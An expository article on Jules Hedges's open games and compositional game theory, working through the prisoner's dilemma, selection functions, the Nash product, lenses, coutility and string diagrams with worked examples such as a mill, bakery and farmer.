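# Open games and compositional game theory as models of strategic agents

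## Games, equilibria and the problem of building large games from small ones

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties make choices and the result for each depends on what the others choose. Open games represent such situations as parts with inputs and outputs, so that a modeller can build a large game from small ones played one after another or at the same time. The computer scientist Jules Hedges introduced them in a doctoral thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016), and the theory built around them is called compositional game theory. Most of the difficulty it addresses already appears in one very small game.

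### The prisoner's dilemma

The police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent (C) or defect by informing (D), and neither sees what the other does. The suspects are the players, and C and D are their moves. Every combination of moves gives each player a payoff, or utility, which is a higher number the more the player likes the result. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the payoffs below, with player 1's number first.

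| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call such a table the normal form of a game. It lists each player's strategies and the payoffs for every combination of them. A strategy is a plan that assigns a move to everything the player might observe before moving. The suspects observe nothing, so here a strategy is just a move. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player, and this game has four profiles.

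A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting gives player 1 more in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for player 2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (D, D), although both players would prefer (C, C).

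The order of moves and what players know also matter, and economists represent them with a game tree. If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move, the tree has two branches that each split in two, with payoffs at the four ends. Player 2 now has four strategies instead of two, because a strategy must specify a response to each of player 1's moves. One strategy is to copy player 1. Against it, player 1 would earn 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, and so would cooperate. But once player 1 has cooperated, player 2 earns 3 by defecting and only 2 by copying, so copying can't be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 defects and player 2 plans to defect after either move.

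Nash equilibrium has a known weakness in games that unfold over time, because it barely constrains what players plan to do in situations that never arise. Suppose the two suspects play the original game twice, learn the first result before the second round, and add up their payoffs. Both plan to defect in the first round, and to cooperate in the second only if both cooperated in the first. They therefore defect in both rounds, and each gets a total of 2. Neither can gain by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. For instance, a player who cooperates in the first round gets 0 and then at most 1. Yet the plan prescribes cooperation after a first round of mutual cooperation, when a player would rather defect and get 3 in the second round instead of 2.

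A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes plans of this kind. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which every player knows what has happened so far. A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the two-round game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for every player to defect in both rounds, whatever happened in the first.

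### Why the parts do not add up

If a single decision-maker chose both suspects' moves to maximise the total payoff, the choice would be (C, C), worth 4, whereas two separate players end up with a total of 2. Two agents who each optimise do not combine into one agent who optimises. Hedges concludes that if every component of a theory must maximise a number, a pair of players cannot be a component, because the pair as a whole does not maximise anything obvious. The thesis therefore lets outcomes be objects of any kind and makes each player's standard of rationality part of the description of the game. The drawback is that textbook results that start from maximisation no longer apply automatically, and dominance, the idea that one move is better whatever the others do, has no general definition in the wider setting.

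Repetition raises a different problem, because the equilibria of a repeated game cannot be worked out from those of the single game alone. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is (D, D), and when the game is played twice, both players still defect in both rounds in equilibrium. Now suppose that after every round another one follows with probability *p*, so that nobody knows which round is the last. Let both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect forever afterwards. Following this plan earns each player 2 per round, an expected total of 2/(1 − *p*). Defecting at once earns 3, followed by 1 in every later round, an expected total of 3 + *p*/(1 − *p*). The first total is at least as large as the second when *p* is one half or more, and cooperation is then an equilibrium, even a subgame perfect one.

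Ghani and colleagues describe such cases as emergent effects, in which the behaviour of a composite system is not a simple function of the behaviour of its parts. Game theorists normally ignore the parts and write down the whole game, which works well for small games but quickly becomes impractical for larger ones. In *Composing games into complex institutions*, Frey, Hedges and colleagues (2021) point out that the number of outcomes grows exponentially as a modeller adds players, choices and stages. Their example is an irrigation system in which three farmers have two options each, which gives 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs. Adding a fourth player who monitors water use brings this to 16 outcomes and 64 payoffs, and changing only the cost of monitoring means editing 8 of the 16 cells. With twenty such players there are more than a million outcomes. Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma give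 each suspect more than two million strategies, because a strategy has to cover each of the 21 situations in which the suspect might move.

Hedges compares this with software. Teams can manage programs with millions of lines because programmers can use a piece of code through its interface, a short description of what goes in and what comes out, without thinking about how it works inside. Game theory had nothing comparable, which in Hedges's view is why game models of that size do not exist. In a later paper, Frey and colleagues, including Hedges, are more cautious about what the new approach achieves. It offers no new equilibria and no faster way of finding the old ones, and a large game may still have hundreds of solutions, but it makes large games easier to write, change and compare. This claim is safer, though it leaves open how much anyone learns about behaviour from a better notation.

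### What it means to compose

A solution concept is a rule, such as Nash equilibrium, that selects some of a game's strategy profiles. It composes if we can compute it for the whole game from information about each part in every context. The equilibria of the parts in isolation are not enough, as the repeated game showed.

The textbook definition of Nash equilibrium does not have this form. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Economic Game Theory*, observe that it posits what counts as an equilibrium between two players without deriving it from anything about each player alone. A derivation would start from one-player games, each consisting of a set of actions and a function that gives the utility of each action. But the prisoner's dilemma does not split into two such games, because player 1's utility for C or D depends on what player 2 does.

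The solution is to leave the utility function open and record which options the player would accept under every possible one. This record is called a selection function. It takes any valuation of the options and returns the set of options the player would accept. To test whether (D, D) is an equilibrium, we hold player 2 at D. Player 1 then values C at 0 and D at 1, and accepts only D. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so (D, D) passes. To test (C, C), we hold player 2 at C. Player 1 now values C at 2 and D at 3 and does not accept C, so (C, C) fails. The test uses the payoff table and each player's own selection function, and doesn't require a prior definition of equilibrium between two players.

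A part in the middle of a larger game also has a past, so everything relevant about its surroundings is contained in a context made up of the state it starts from and a continuation, which is the function that gives the utility resulting from each move the part can output. Emergent effects remain, but Hedges's idea is that each part's description already includes whatever the whole game does, under the particular context that contains all the other parts. This moves the difficulty into the descriptions, since one that covers every context holds far more than a list of equilibria. Such descriptions would be unworkable if a context had to spell out every game that might come later, but the continuation reduces all later players and stages, however many there are, to a single function from moves to utilities.

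### Boxes and wires

The mathematics for joining parts comes from category theory, which studies structures through the ways their pieces connect. Open games need little of it at first. A process has an input and an output, each with a type, which is the set of values that may pass through it. One can join a process from type X to type Y end to end with a process from Y to Z to get a process from X to Z. One can also set any two processes side by side, where they run independently. Mathematicians call a collection of processes with these two operations a symmetric monoidal category if a few unsurprising laws hold. By one of these laws, two chains running side by side form the same process whether one joins up each chain first and then sets the chains next to each other, or first pairs the early stages and the late stages and then joins the pairs.

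Because of such laws, a formula can be replaced by a string diagram, a drawing of boxes and wires that has an exact mathematical meaning and can be read as a composite game. The diagram for the prisoner's dilemma has one box for each player, one above the other. From each box, a wire carrying C or D runs right into a third box, which holds the payoff table. Two wires carrying numerical payoffs leave the third box and turn back to the left, one to each player. These backward wires set the diagrams apart. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains that they represent the players' reasoning about how their surroundings would react to a move, which flows from the future to the present. A diagram with no loose wires is an ordinary game. Removing the payoff box leaves an open game, in which the two players' loose wires can be connected to a different payoff table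 or to a longer game.

Ghani and colleagues give an example that uses both ways of joining. A tyre monopolist sets a price, and two rival car makers observe it and simultaneously decide how many cars to build. The diagram has one box followed by two boxes side by side. A game tree can also represent this situation, but it has to put one car maker's decision after the other's and mark which branches the second car maker cannot tell apart.

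### Where the framework came from

Pavlovic (2009), in *A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality*, proposed treating games as processes, with moves as inputs and payoffs as outputs. Each player has a response to the moves of the others, and an equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a profile of moves that the combined responses map to itself. Separately, Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva brought selection functions into game theory from proof theory, where an operation they had studied turned out to compute subgame perfect equilibria. Their games were sequential; Hedges extended the theory to simultaneous moves in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013). When one game follows another, the later game should produce the utility that players in the earlier one care about, but with selection functions alone the modeller had to supply that utility from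 outside. According to *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025), open games solve this problem.

Hedges worked out most of the theory in two weeks in February 2015, testing candidate definitions as Haskell programs before writing them down as mathematics. The paper with Neil Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn followed as a preprint in 2016 and was published in 2018. It showed that open games reproduce the textbook Nash equilibria for simultaneous games and for a basic class of sequential ones, provided players do not randomise. Hedges acknowledges in the thesis that several old problems remain. The rules of a game must still be fixed in advance and known to everyone, small changes in them can still overturn a prediction, and the theory does not explain which equilibrium players will settle on when there are several.

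People who study AI incentives became interested because developers build AI agents to achieve objectives, which makes standard economic models a natural way to describe them. However, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that the way developers build these agents can also make them depart from what economic theory predicts. In *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023), the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics proposed using compositional game theory to simulate markets and supply chains run by AI, where decisions that look independent may all come from the same system.

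## Selection functions as descriptions of what a player wants

A selection function, which turns any valuation of a player's options into the set of options the player would accept, has the type

(X → R) → P(X)

where X is the set of moves open to the player and R is the set of outcomes. X → R stands for the functions from X to R. Each of these is a valuation, which assigns an outcome to every move. P(X) is the set of all subsets of X, so the result is a set of moves, with several members when the player finds several moves acceptable. Because the input is itself a function, games built from selection functions are known as higher-order games.

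A selection function describes the player, separately from the situation, which is described by the valuation. Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, give the example of a driver who buys the cheapest petrol. The valuation is the list of prices, and the selection function is to minimise. If prices change, the driver may buy a different fuel, but the selection function stays the same, and the driver can use it again to choose a hotel. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, speak of an agent's "personality" or "goals".

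### Maximising, matching and differing

The standard selection function is argmax, which returns the moves with the highest value. For a valuation *k*,

argmax(*k*) = {*x* in X such that *k*(*x*) ≥ *k*(*x*′) for every *x*′ in X}.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect whose partner cooperates has *k*(C) = 2 and *k*(D) = 3, so argmax returns {D}. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) also uses a looser version, ε-argmax, which accepts a move *x* if *k*(*x*) ≥ *k*(*x*′) − ε for every move *x*′. Here ε is the most utility the player is willing to forgo, and an accepted move need not resemble the best one. With ε = 1, each suspect accepts both moves whatever the other does, so all four strategy profiles become equilibria.

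The previous two rules need outcomes that are numbers, or at least ordered. The fixpoint rule needs no ordering, but outcomes must be the same kind of thing as moves, so that R = X. It returns the moves that produce themselves as outcomes, fix(*k*) = {*x* such that *k*(*x*) = *x*}. The anti-fixpoint rule returns the moves for which *k*(*x*) ≠ *x*. With two options, A and B, there are only four possible valuations, so we can write out the fixpoint and anti-fixpoint rules in full.

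| Choosing A leads to | Choosing B leads to | Fixpoint player accepts | Anti-fixpoint player accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B |
| B | B | B | A |
| A | B | A and B | A and B (no move differs) |
| B | A | A and B (no move matches) | A and B |

If no move achieves the goal, the table lists the player as content with any move. This convention comes from *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015). Neither player ever ranks A against B.

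### The Nash product

The Nash product joins two selection functions into one by letting each player choose while the other's choice is held fixed. Let *k*(*x*, *y*) give a pair of outcomes, *k*₁ for player 1 and *k*₂ for player 2, and let the players have selection functions δ₁ and δ₂. The product, written δ₁ ⊗ δ₂, accepts the pair (*x*, *y*) exactly when

*x* is in δ₁(*k*₁(–, *y*)) and *y* is in δ₂(*k*₂(*x*, –)).

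The dash marks the place left open, so *k*₁(–, *y*) is player 1's valuation when player 2 sticks to *y*.

In the prisoner's dilemma, argmax returns {D} for player 1 whether we fix player 2's move at C or D. Player 1 is therefore satisfied with two profiles, (D, C) and (D, D). If we fix player 1's move instead, player 2 is satisfied with (C, D) and (D, D), so (D, D) is the only profile that satisfies both players.

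Ghani sums this up in the equation Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax. The left side is the rule that takes a payoff table for two players and returns its Nash equilibria, and the right side is the calculation we have just done. The two sides agree for every table, because neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy if and only if each player's strategy maximises their payoff against the other's. We can replace either argmax with another selection function, and the strategy profiles that then satisfy both players are called selection equilibria. The product is a selection function on pairs of moves, so we can add a third player in the same way.

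Ghani and colleagues use this freedom to build three familiar games without any payoffs. They let each player's outcome be the other player's move, so two crossing wires replace the payoff box in the string diagram. Whatever player 1 does, the outcome is player 2's move, so player 1's valuation is constant. If both players follow the fixpoint rule, each accepts only the move the other has made, and the equilibria are (A, A) and (B, B). This is a coordination game, like that of two strangers who want to meet in New York and must each choose whether to wait at Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building. If both players follow the anti-fixpoint rule, the equilibria are (A, B) and (B, A).

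With one player of each kind, an equilibrium would need both *x* = *y* and *x* ≠ *y*, so none exists. This game is matching pennies, in which two people each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The Nash product can therefore return the empty set even when neither of its parts ever does, meaning that each player always has an acceptable move. In ordinary finite games, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players can randomise, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* extends the theorem to games defined by selection functions.

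### The beauty contest

The main example in *Higher-Order Game Theory* is a variant of a contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Three judges vote for contestant A or B, and the majority decides. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't care who wins, but want to have voted for the winner. A utility function that depends only on who wins can't express what judges 2 and 3 want. The usual remedy is to treat all eight combinations of votes as outcomes, work out the winner of each, check who voted for that winner and assign payoffs by hand. With selection functions, the modeller gives judge 1 argmax, gives the other two the fixpoint rule and leaves the majority rule unchanged.

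Suppose the votes are A, A, B. With the first two votes fixed, A wins whatever judge 3 does, so the fixpoint rule accepts only A, and judge 3 regrets voting for B. Now suppose the votes are A, B, B. The other two judges are split, so judge 2 decides the result and votes for the winner either way. Judge 3 is in the same position, and judge 1 can't change the result, so this profile is an equilibrium. AAA, BAA and BBB are also equilibria. In all four, judges 2 and 3 vote together, so judge 1 has no influence.

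Hedges and colleagues compare this with a test based only on outcomes, which a profile passes if an acceptable vote would have produced the actual winner. AAB passes because A won and judge 3 could have voted for A. Six of the eight profiles pass, including two in which a judge who wanted to back the winner backed the loser. The fixpoint rule avoids this mistake because it can accept one move and reject another that leads to the same outcome, which argmax never does. If all three judges follow the fixpoint rule, only the unanimous votes AAA and BBB are equilibria, while every profile passes the outcome test. If all three are punks, the paper's term for judges who want to be in the minority, the equilibria are the six votes that split two to one.

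### Is this a richer account of agents?

Many kinds of behaviour fit the definition of a selection function. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) models satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough, as accepting any outcome within a fixed distance of what an ideal move would bring. It also describes an honest agent who maximises over legal actions only, and a less honest one who breaks the law once the reward passes a threshold. A cautious traveller, indifferent between three beaches, goes to the one with the most roads leading to it, in case of traffic. Someone who can't compare certain outcomes accepts any option not known to be worse than another available one.

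One of their examples, a restaurant guest who always orders the second most expensive wine, conflicts with utility maximisation. If the wines cost 20, 30 and 40, the guest orders the one at 30. If the wine at 40 runs out, the guest orders the one at 20, although the one at 30 is still available. No fixed ranking of the three wines produces both choices.

However, economists can usually recover such behaviour by redescribing the outcomes. In the beauty contest, they can give judges 2 and 3 a payoff of 1 for voting with the winner and 0 otherwise, and the Nash equilibria are then the same four profiles. Hedges and colleagues also print this payoff table, which weakens their claim that their method describes players for whom no utility function exists. The same approach works for any game with simultaneous moves in which every player always has an acceptable move. For each combination of the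 other players' moves, a player gets 1 for every acceptable move and 0 for the rest. A move then maximises the player's payoff exactly when the selection function accepts it, so the Nash equilibria of the new game are the selection equilibria of the old one. For a fixed game of this kind, payoffs can therefore produce every set of equilibria that selection functions can.

A selection function can stay the same when the game changes. If two more judges join the contest, a utility function has to score 32 combinations of votes again, but the rule "vote for the winner" still applies. Hedges and colleagues also cite an objection by the economist Amartya Sen. An agent who obeys a moral constraint may behave as if maximising some utility function, but that function "need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". The choice of description matters to anyone who wants to know why an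 agent acts as it does or what it would do under different rules, but much less to someone who only wants the equilibria of one game.

Selection functions are so general that they put almost no constraint on what counts as a preference. Hedges and colleagues allow the set of outcomes an agent considers good to be "totally arbitrary". In the table of A and B above, there are four valuations, and under each one a player may accept A, B or both. That makes 3⁴ = 81 selection functions that always accept something. Only three of them come from ranking the two outcomes, by preferring A, preferring B or being indifferent. Most of the other 78 don't describe recognisable preferences. Observed choices can refute the hypothesis that someone maximises a particular utility function, or follows the fixpoint rule, but they can hardly refute the hypothesis that someone has a selection function. Utility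 theory becomes just as empty if economists may redescribe outcomes as they please. Selection functions are therefore better understood as a language for stating theories of behaviour than as a theory themselves. Hedges and colleagues present them in much the same way, as an organising framework that leaves open which model of choice to use.

Hedges (2016) notes that higher-order game theory also assumes that each player's selection function is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This assumption becomes more demanding when goals can be this varied.

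### Taking turns

The Nash product suits simultaneous moves. For moves in turn, Escardó and Oliva use another product, with selection functions that return a single move. In their example, a driver chooses a petrol station, and its owner then decides which fuel to sell the driver. Let *q*(*x*, *y*) be the price of fuel *y* at station *x*. The driver's selection function ε minimises, and the owner's, δ, maximises. The calculation has three steps:

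1. For every station *x*, find the owner's choice, *f*(*x*) = δ(*q*(*x*, –)).
2. Find the driver's choice given those responses, *a* = ε(*q*(–, *f*(–))), where the same station fills both dashes.
3. Return the pair (*a*, *f*(*a*)).

Suppose one station has fuels at 1.50 and 1.90 a litre, and another has fuels at 1.60 and 1.80. The owner would charge 1.90 at the first station and 1.80 at the second, so the driver goes to the second. The fuel at 1.50 doesn't matter because the driver would never get it. Here the owner's response changes with the station, whereas the Nash product would hold the owner's fuel fixed while the driver considers another station.

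Game theorists call this method backward induction, because it solves the last move first. The function *f* also covers the station the driver avoids, so the owner's plan is optimal there too, as subgame perfection requires. For longer games we apply the product repeatedly, and when every player maximises their own payoff, the result is the play of a subgame perfect equilibrium. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) states that this holds even for infinitely many rounds if the outcome function is continuous (roughly, moves in the distant future make little difference), although textbooks often say backward induction needs a last round. Escardó and Oliva (2022), in *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types*, extended the method to games in which earlier moves determine which moves are available later, and wrote a program that computes the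 optimal strategies.

When a player is indifferent between moves, a multi-valued version of the product can fail to return exactly the subgame perfect plays. Suppose player 1 can stop and receive 1, or continue, in which case player 2 gives player 1 either 2 or 0 and is indifferent between them. In one subgame perfect play, player 1 continues and receives 2. In the other, player 1 stops because player 2 plans to give 0. The product has to combine 2 and 0 into one value for continuing. If it uses the larger number, player 1 continues, and the product returns both continuations, including the one in which player 1 gets 0 and should have stopped. If it uses the smaller number, player 1 stops, and the product misses the play in which player 1 receives 2. Bolt and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the values solves this in general. The product returns exactly the subgame perfect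 plays, for every second player and every outcome function, only if the first player's selection function ignores the valuation.

Selection functions have a more basic limitation, even without ties. Both players' valuations come from *q*, which the modeller has to write down in advance for the whole game. The owner's selection function takes a valuation and returns a fuel, but it doesn't return a price to the driver. The second step works only because *q* already contains the price of every fuel at every station. If the owner first had to buy fuel from a wholesaler, the modeller would have to write a new *q* covering all three decisions, rather than attach the wholesaler's decision to the existing game and read off the driver's new prices. For the later game to compute the driver's prices itself, its description would need a second function that returns a value to the driver.

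## Lenses and the definition of an open game

The function that selection functions lack, one that returns a value to an earlier player, is half of a lens. A lens is a pair of functions, one carrying information forward and one carrying a value back. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) has

- a forward map *v*: X → Y
- a backward map *u*: X × R → S.

The forward map turns an input *x* into an output *y*. When something further along responds to *y* with a value *r*, the backward map combines *r* with the original *x* and returns a value *s* to the source of *x*.

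Lenses are familiar from database theory, where a lens picks out part of a record, as Hedges (2017) explains in *Coherence for lenses and open games*. The forward map extracts the part, and the backward map takes the old record and a new value for the part and returns the updated record. In his example, the record is a pair of whole numbers, and the lens replaces the first with "true" or "false". Updating (3, 7) with "true" gives (true, 7). The backward map needs the old record because the new value doesn't contain the 7.

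The backward value can also be money. *Lenses for philosophers* (Hedges, 2018) describes a lens that takes *x* and the monetary value of *y*, and returns the monetary value of *x*. For example, a mill might make 0.8 kilograms of flour from each kilogram of grain and charge 0.20 per kilogram of grain. Its forward map turns 100 kilograms of grain into 80 kilograms of flour. If the flour is worth 220, its backward map subtracts the charge of 20 and returns 200 as the value of the grain.

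Now add a bakery that makes 1.5 loaves from each kilogram of flour, at a cost of 1 per kilogram. The 80 kilograms of flour become 120 loaves, and suppose these sell for 300. The bakery's backward map subtracts 80, which leaves 220 for the flour, and the mill's backward map subtracts 20, which leaves 200 for the grain. In general, if a lens (*v*, *u*) from (X, S) to (Y, R) comes before a lens (*v*′, *u*′) from (Y, R) to (Z, Q), the two together form a lens from (X, S) to (Z, Q):

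- forward: *x* ↦ *v*′(*v*(*x*))
- backward: (*x*, *q*) ↦ *u*(*x*, *u*′(*v*(*x*), *q*)).

The forward map *v* appears in the backward formula because the bakery's cost depends on the 80 kilograms of flour, and we only get that number by running the mill forward from 100 kilograms of grain.

Hedges wrote down this rule for games in 2015 without knowing that it was already in use elsewhere, and long spoke of "weird" or "entangled" information flow. The computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons recognised the lenses during a seminar in Oxford. Hedges counts at least nine independent discoveries, the earliest by the logician Kurt Gödel, who lectured on it in 1941. In Gödel's version, a proof that A implies B is a lens that turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and counter-proofs of B back into counter-proofs of A.

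Database theorists usually require lenses to obey certain laws, for instance that putting back an unchanged part leaves the record unchanged. We can't state such a law for most games, because the value that comes back is a payoff, not a new version of the move. Cezar Ionescu therefore suggested the name "outlaw lenses".

### The four parts

An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

- a set Σ of strategy profiles
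- a play function P: Σ × X → Y, which gives the move that results when the players follow a strategy profile after a given observation
- a coplay function C: Σ × X × R → S, which gives the value that the game returns to whatever came before it
- a best response relation on Σ for every context (*x*, *k*), where *x* is in X and *k* is a function from Y to R.

If we fix a strategy profile, play and coplay together form an ordinary lens. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, with a best response relation added. The CyberCat Institute's *Build Your Own Open Games Engine Bootcamp* combines the family into one lens, called the arena, with strategies as parameters.

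The best response relation links a profile σ to a profile σ′ when each player would accept their strategy in σ′ if everyone else followed σ. An equilibrium is a profile that the relation links to itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the relation links all four profiles only to (D, D), so (D, D) is the only equilibrium. Unlike a list of equilibria, the relation also records how players would respond to profiles that are not equilibria.

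Ghani and colleagues place no conditions on any of the four parts, so the definition also covers objects that nobody would call games, such as one whose best response relation ignores payoffs. In practice, they are interested in the open games that a modeller can build from a few simple ones.

### Coutility and the champagne

X contains the observations that players can make, Y contains their moves, and R contains the utilities that may result. S contains the coutilities, the values that the game returns to whatever came before it. In *Bayesian open games*, Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2023) call S the most mysterious of the four.

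Ghani and colleagues explain it with a bottle of champagne. Someone gets a bonus at work and wants to celebrate. Buying a bottle in a shop is a simple decision, because the buyer pays the price and gets the bottle. But suppose the buyer gives the money to a friend who knows more about champagne. What the buyer gets for the money now depends on what the friend does, and on shops that nobody has described yet. If the friend also returns any change, we can describe the friend as an open game with these types:

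| Type | General meaning | For the friend |
|---|---|---|
| X | observations | the bonus and the money received |
| Y | moves | what to ask for in a shop |
| R | utility | a bottle and its price |
| S | coutility | a bottle and the change |

If the friend received 50 and the bottle cost 35, coplay returns the bottle and 15. Calculating the change requires the 50, which is part of the friend's observation. The bottle and the change are coutility for the friend's game and utility for the buyer's, because the S of a later game is the R of an earlier one. Neither utility nor coutility has to be a number.

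*Games with players* (Capucci, 2021) compares coutility with the textbook concept of a player's continuation value, the payoff the player will eventually get if play passes through a given point. In the petrol example, the driver's continuation value is a price of 1.90 at one station and 1.80 at the other. Backward induction calculates these prices while solving the game, but the game tree doesn't contain them. Coplay makes the calculation part of the game's description.

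However, Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, objects that it is hard to see why the definition should include coplay, which in most published examples either returns its input unchanged or discards it. Capucci proposes sending entire payoff functions backward instead of single payoffs. Coplay then follows from play, because the values of all positions after a move, together with the move made from each earlier position, determine the values of the earlier positions. In its simplest form, this version makes all players share one type of payoff and lets each of them see everyone else's payoffs, a drawback that Capucci acknowledges. The objection shows that the general form of coplay is seldom necessary, but a coplay function that merely passes a value on is still needed to get the champagne to the buyer.

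### Contexts and continuations

In a context (*x*, *k*), the state *x* represents the past and the continuation *k* represents the future. A continuation can replace a long series of later events because a lens followed by a continuation is again a continuation. Hedges (2017), in *Morphisms of open games*, gives the rule. If *k* assigns a value to each output of a lens (*v*, *u*), then the value of an input *x* is

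*k*′(*x*) = *u*(*x*, *k*(*v*(*x*))).

Suppose loaves sell for 2.50 each. A kilogram of flour makes 1.5 loaves worth 3.75 and costs 1 to bake, so *y* kilograms of flour are worth 2.75*y*. A kilogram of grain makes 0.8 kilograms of flour worth 2.20 and costs 0.20 to mill, so *x* kilograms of grain are worth 2*x*. A farmer with grain to sell can therefore treat the mill, the bakery and the bread market as a single function, 2*x*. Adding a delivery company between the bakery and the market would change the formula but still give one function from kilograms to money. The same calculation works if the later stages contain players, because fixing their strategies turns each stage into a lens.

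Contexts contain continuations rather than whole games. For a player with two moves, a continuation is a pair of payoffs, one for each move. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, there are 16 such pairs, however many games could produce them. If contexts contained whole games, the definition of an open game would depend on all other open games, which are too numerous to form a set.

Contexts are also made of lenses. Let 1 be a set with a single element. A lens from (1, 1) to (X, S) is equivalent to a choice of *x*, since its backward map carries no information. A lens from (Y, R) to (1, 1) is equivalent to a function from Y to R, because its forward map discards *y* and its backward map turns *y* into *r*. Placing a game in a context therefore means joining lenses end to end, with the past on the left and the future on the right. Capucci's slogan for this is "Time flows clockwise", because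 information runs right along the top of the diagram, turns at the payoff function and returns along the bottom.

The definition assumes that a player needs to know nothing about the future except the payoff of each move, so two futures with the same payoffs count as the same future. If the champagne buyer cares whether the friend bought the bottle or stole it, the modeller has to count bought and stolen bottles as different members of R. The assumption matters little when we test for Nash equilibrium, because that test holds everyone else's strategy fixed, and a player who knows those strategies can work out the payoff of each move. It is stronger when players are uncertain about the past or the future. Bolt and colleagues had to use a richer kind of context for such games and replace lenses with a generalisation called optics.

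### Atomic games

Ghani and colleagues build their games from three kinds of atomic open game: decisions, functions and counits.

A decision represents one player making one choice, and has the type (X, 1) → (Y, ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers. A strategy is a function σ from observations to moves, and play applies it, so P(σ, *x*) = σ(*x*). Coplay returns nothing. In the context (*x*, *k*), the player accepts every strategy σ′ for which

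σ′(*x*) is in argmax(*k*).

The player's previous strategy makes no difference, because there are no other players to respond to. To describe a player who doesn't maximise, we replace argmax with another selection function.

Suppose the farmer has 100 kilograms of grain after a dry or a wet summer, and can either sell it through the mill or feed it to the animals, which saves 150 on other feed. When a loaf costs 2.50, the continuation is *k*(sell) = 200 and *k*(feed) = 150. If the price falls to 2.00, the 120 loaves bring in 240. After baking and milling costs of 100, *k*(sell) is 140, while *k*(feed) is still 150. The farmer has four strategies, and the table shows which ones the farmer accepts after a dry summer.

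| After a dry summer | After a wet summer | Loaf at 2.50 | Loaf at 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sell | sell | accepts | rejects |
| sell | feed | accepts | rejects |
| feed | sell | rejects | accepts |
| feed | feed | rejects | accepts |

The farmer's open game is the same in both price columns, and only the context differs. The farmer accepts some strategies with a poor plan for a wet summer. At 2.50 a loaf, for instance, the farmer accepts "sell if dry, feed if wet", although feeding after a wet summer would lose 50 at the same prices. The context contains only the dry summer, so the plan for a wet one doesn't affect whether the farmer accepts the strategy. Bolt and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, Nash equilibria of sequential games built from such decisions need not be subgame perfect.

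Functions do the calculations between decisions. A function from X to Y can become an open game in two ways. It can act on forward information, with type (X, 1) → (Y, 1), or on backward values, with type (1, Y) → (1, X). For example, the function that copies its input lets both car makers observe the tyre monopolist's price. Functions contain no players, so they have just one strategy, and it is always in equilibrium. This convention is used because a profile should fail to be an equilibrium only if some player has a reason to change their strategy.

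A counit has the type (X, X) → (1, 1). Its forward map discards *x* and its backward map returns *x*, so it feeds an outcome back as utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, a function turns the two moves into two payoffs, and a counit sends the payoffs back to the players. To build the mill, we copy the amount of grain, send one copy forward to become flour, and use a counit to send the other back to the function that subtracts the milling charge.

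The finished prisoner's dilemma has the type (1, 1) → (1, 1), so it has nothing left to connect and only one context. It consists of a set of four strategy profiles and a best response relation. Ghani and colleagues treat open games as equal if they differ only in the names of their strategy profiles, so the prisoner's dilemma is equal to a game in which a single player chooses a number from 1 to 4 and receives that amount. Both games have four profiles, one of which is the best response to all four. More elaborate versions of the theory distinguish such games. In the simpler version, a reader can tell how many players there are only from how the modeller built the game.

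### Why wires bend only one way

In a string diagram, a counit is a wire that runs to the right, turns and comes back. A wire that ran to the left and turned to the right would need an open game of type (1, 1) → (X, X) whose forward output always equalled the value arriving on its backward wire. No lens can do this, because the forward map of a lens doesn't take the backward value as an input, so here it could only produce a fixed element of X.

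Such a wire would let players observe the result of a move before making it. Suppose bread cost 2.50, and the farmer could see the final value of the grain in advance and followed the rule "sell if it is 150, feed if it is 200". Seeing 150, the farmer would sell and get 200. Seeing 200, the farmer would feed the animals and get 150. Neither observation could be correct. Under the opposite rule both would be correct, and nothing would determine which one the farmer saw. Lenses avoid such loops because we can calculate all the forward values first and then use them to calculate the backward ones. The farmer can still reason about what each move would bring, since the continuation contains that information.

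The way lenses work rules out these bends, but other constructions can allow them. *The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) describes a variant called computable open games, which replaces the underlying structure and forms a compact closed category, in which wires can bend both ways.

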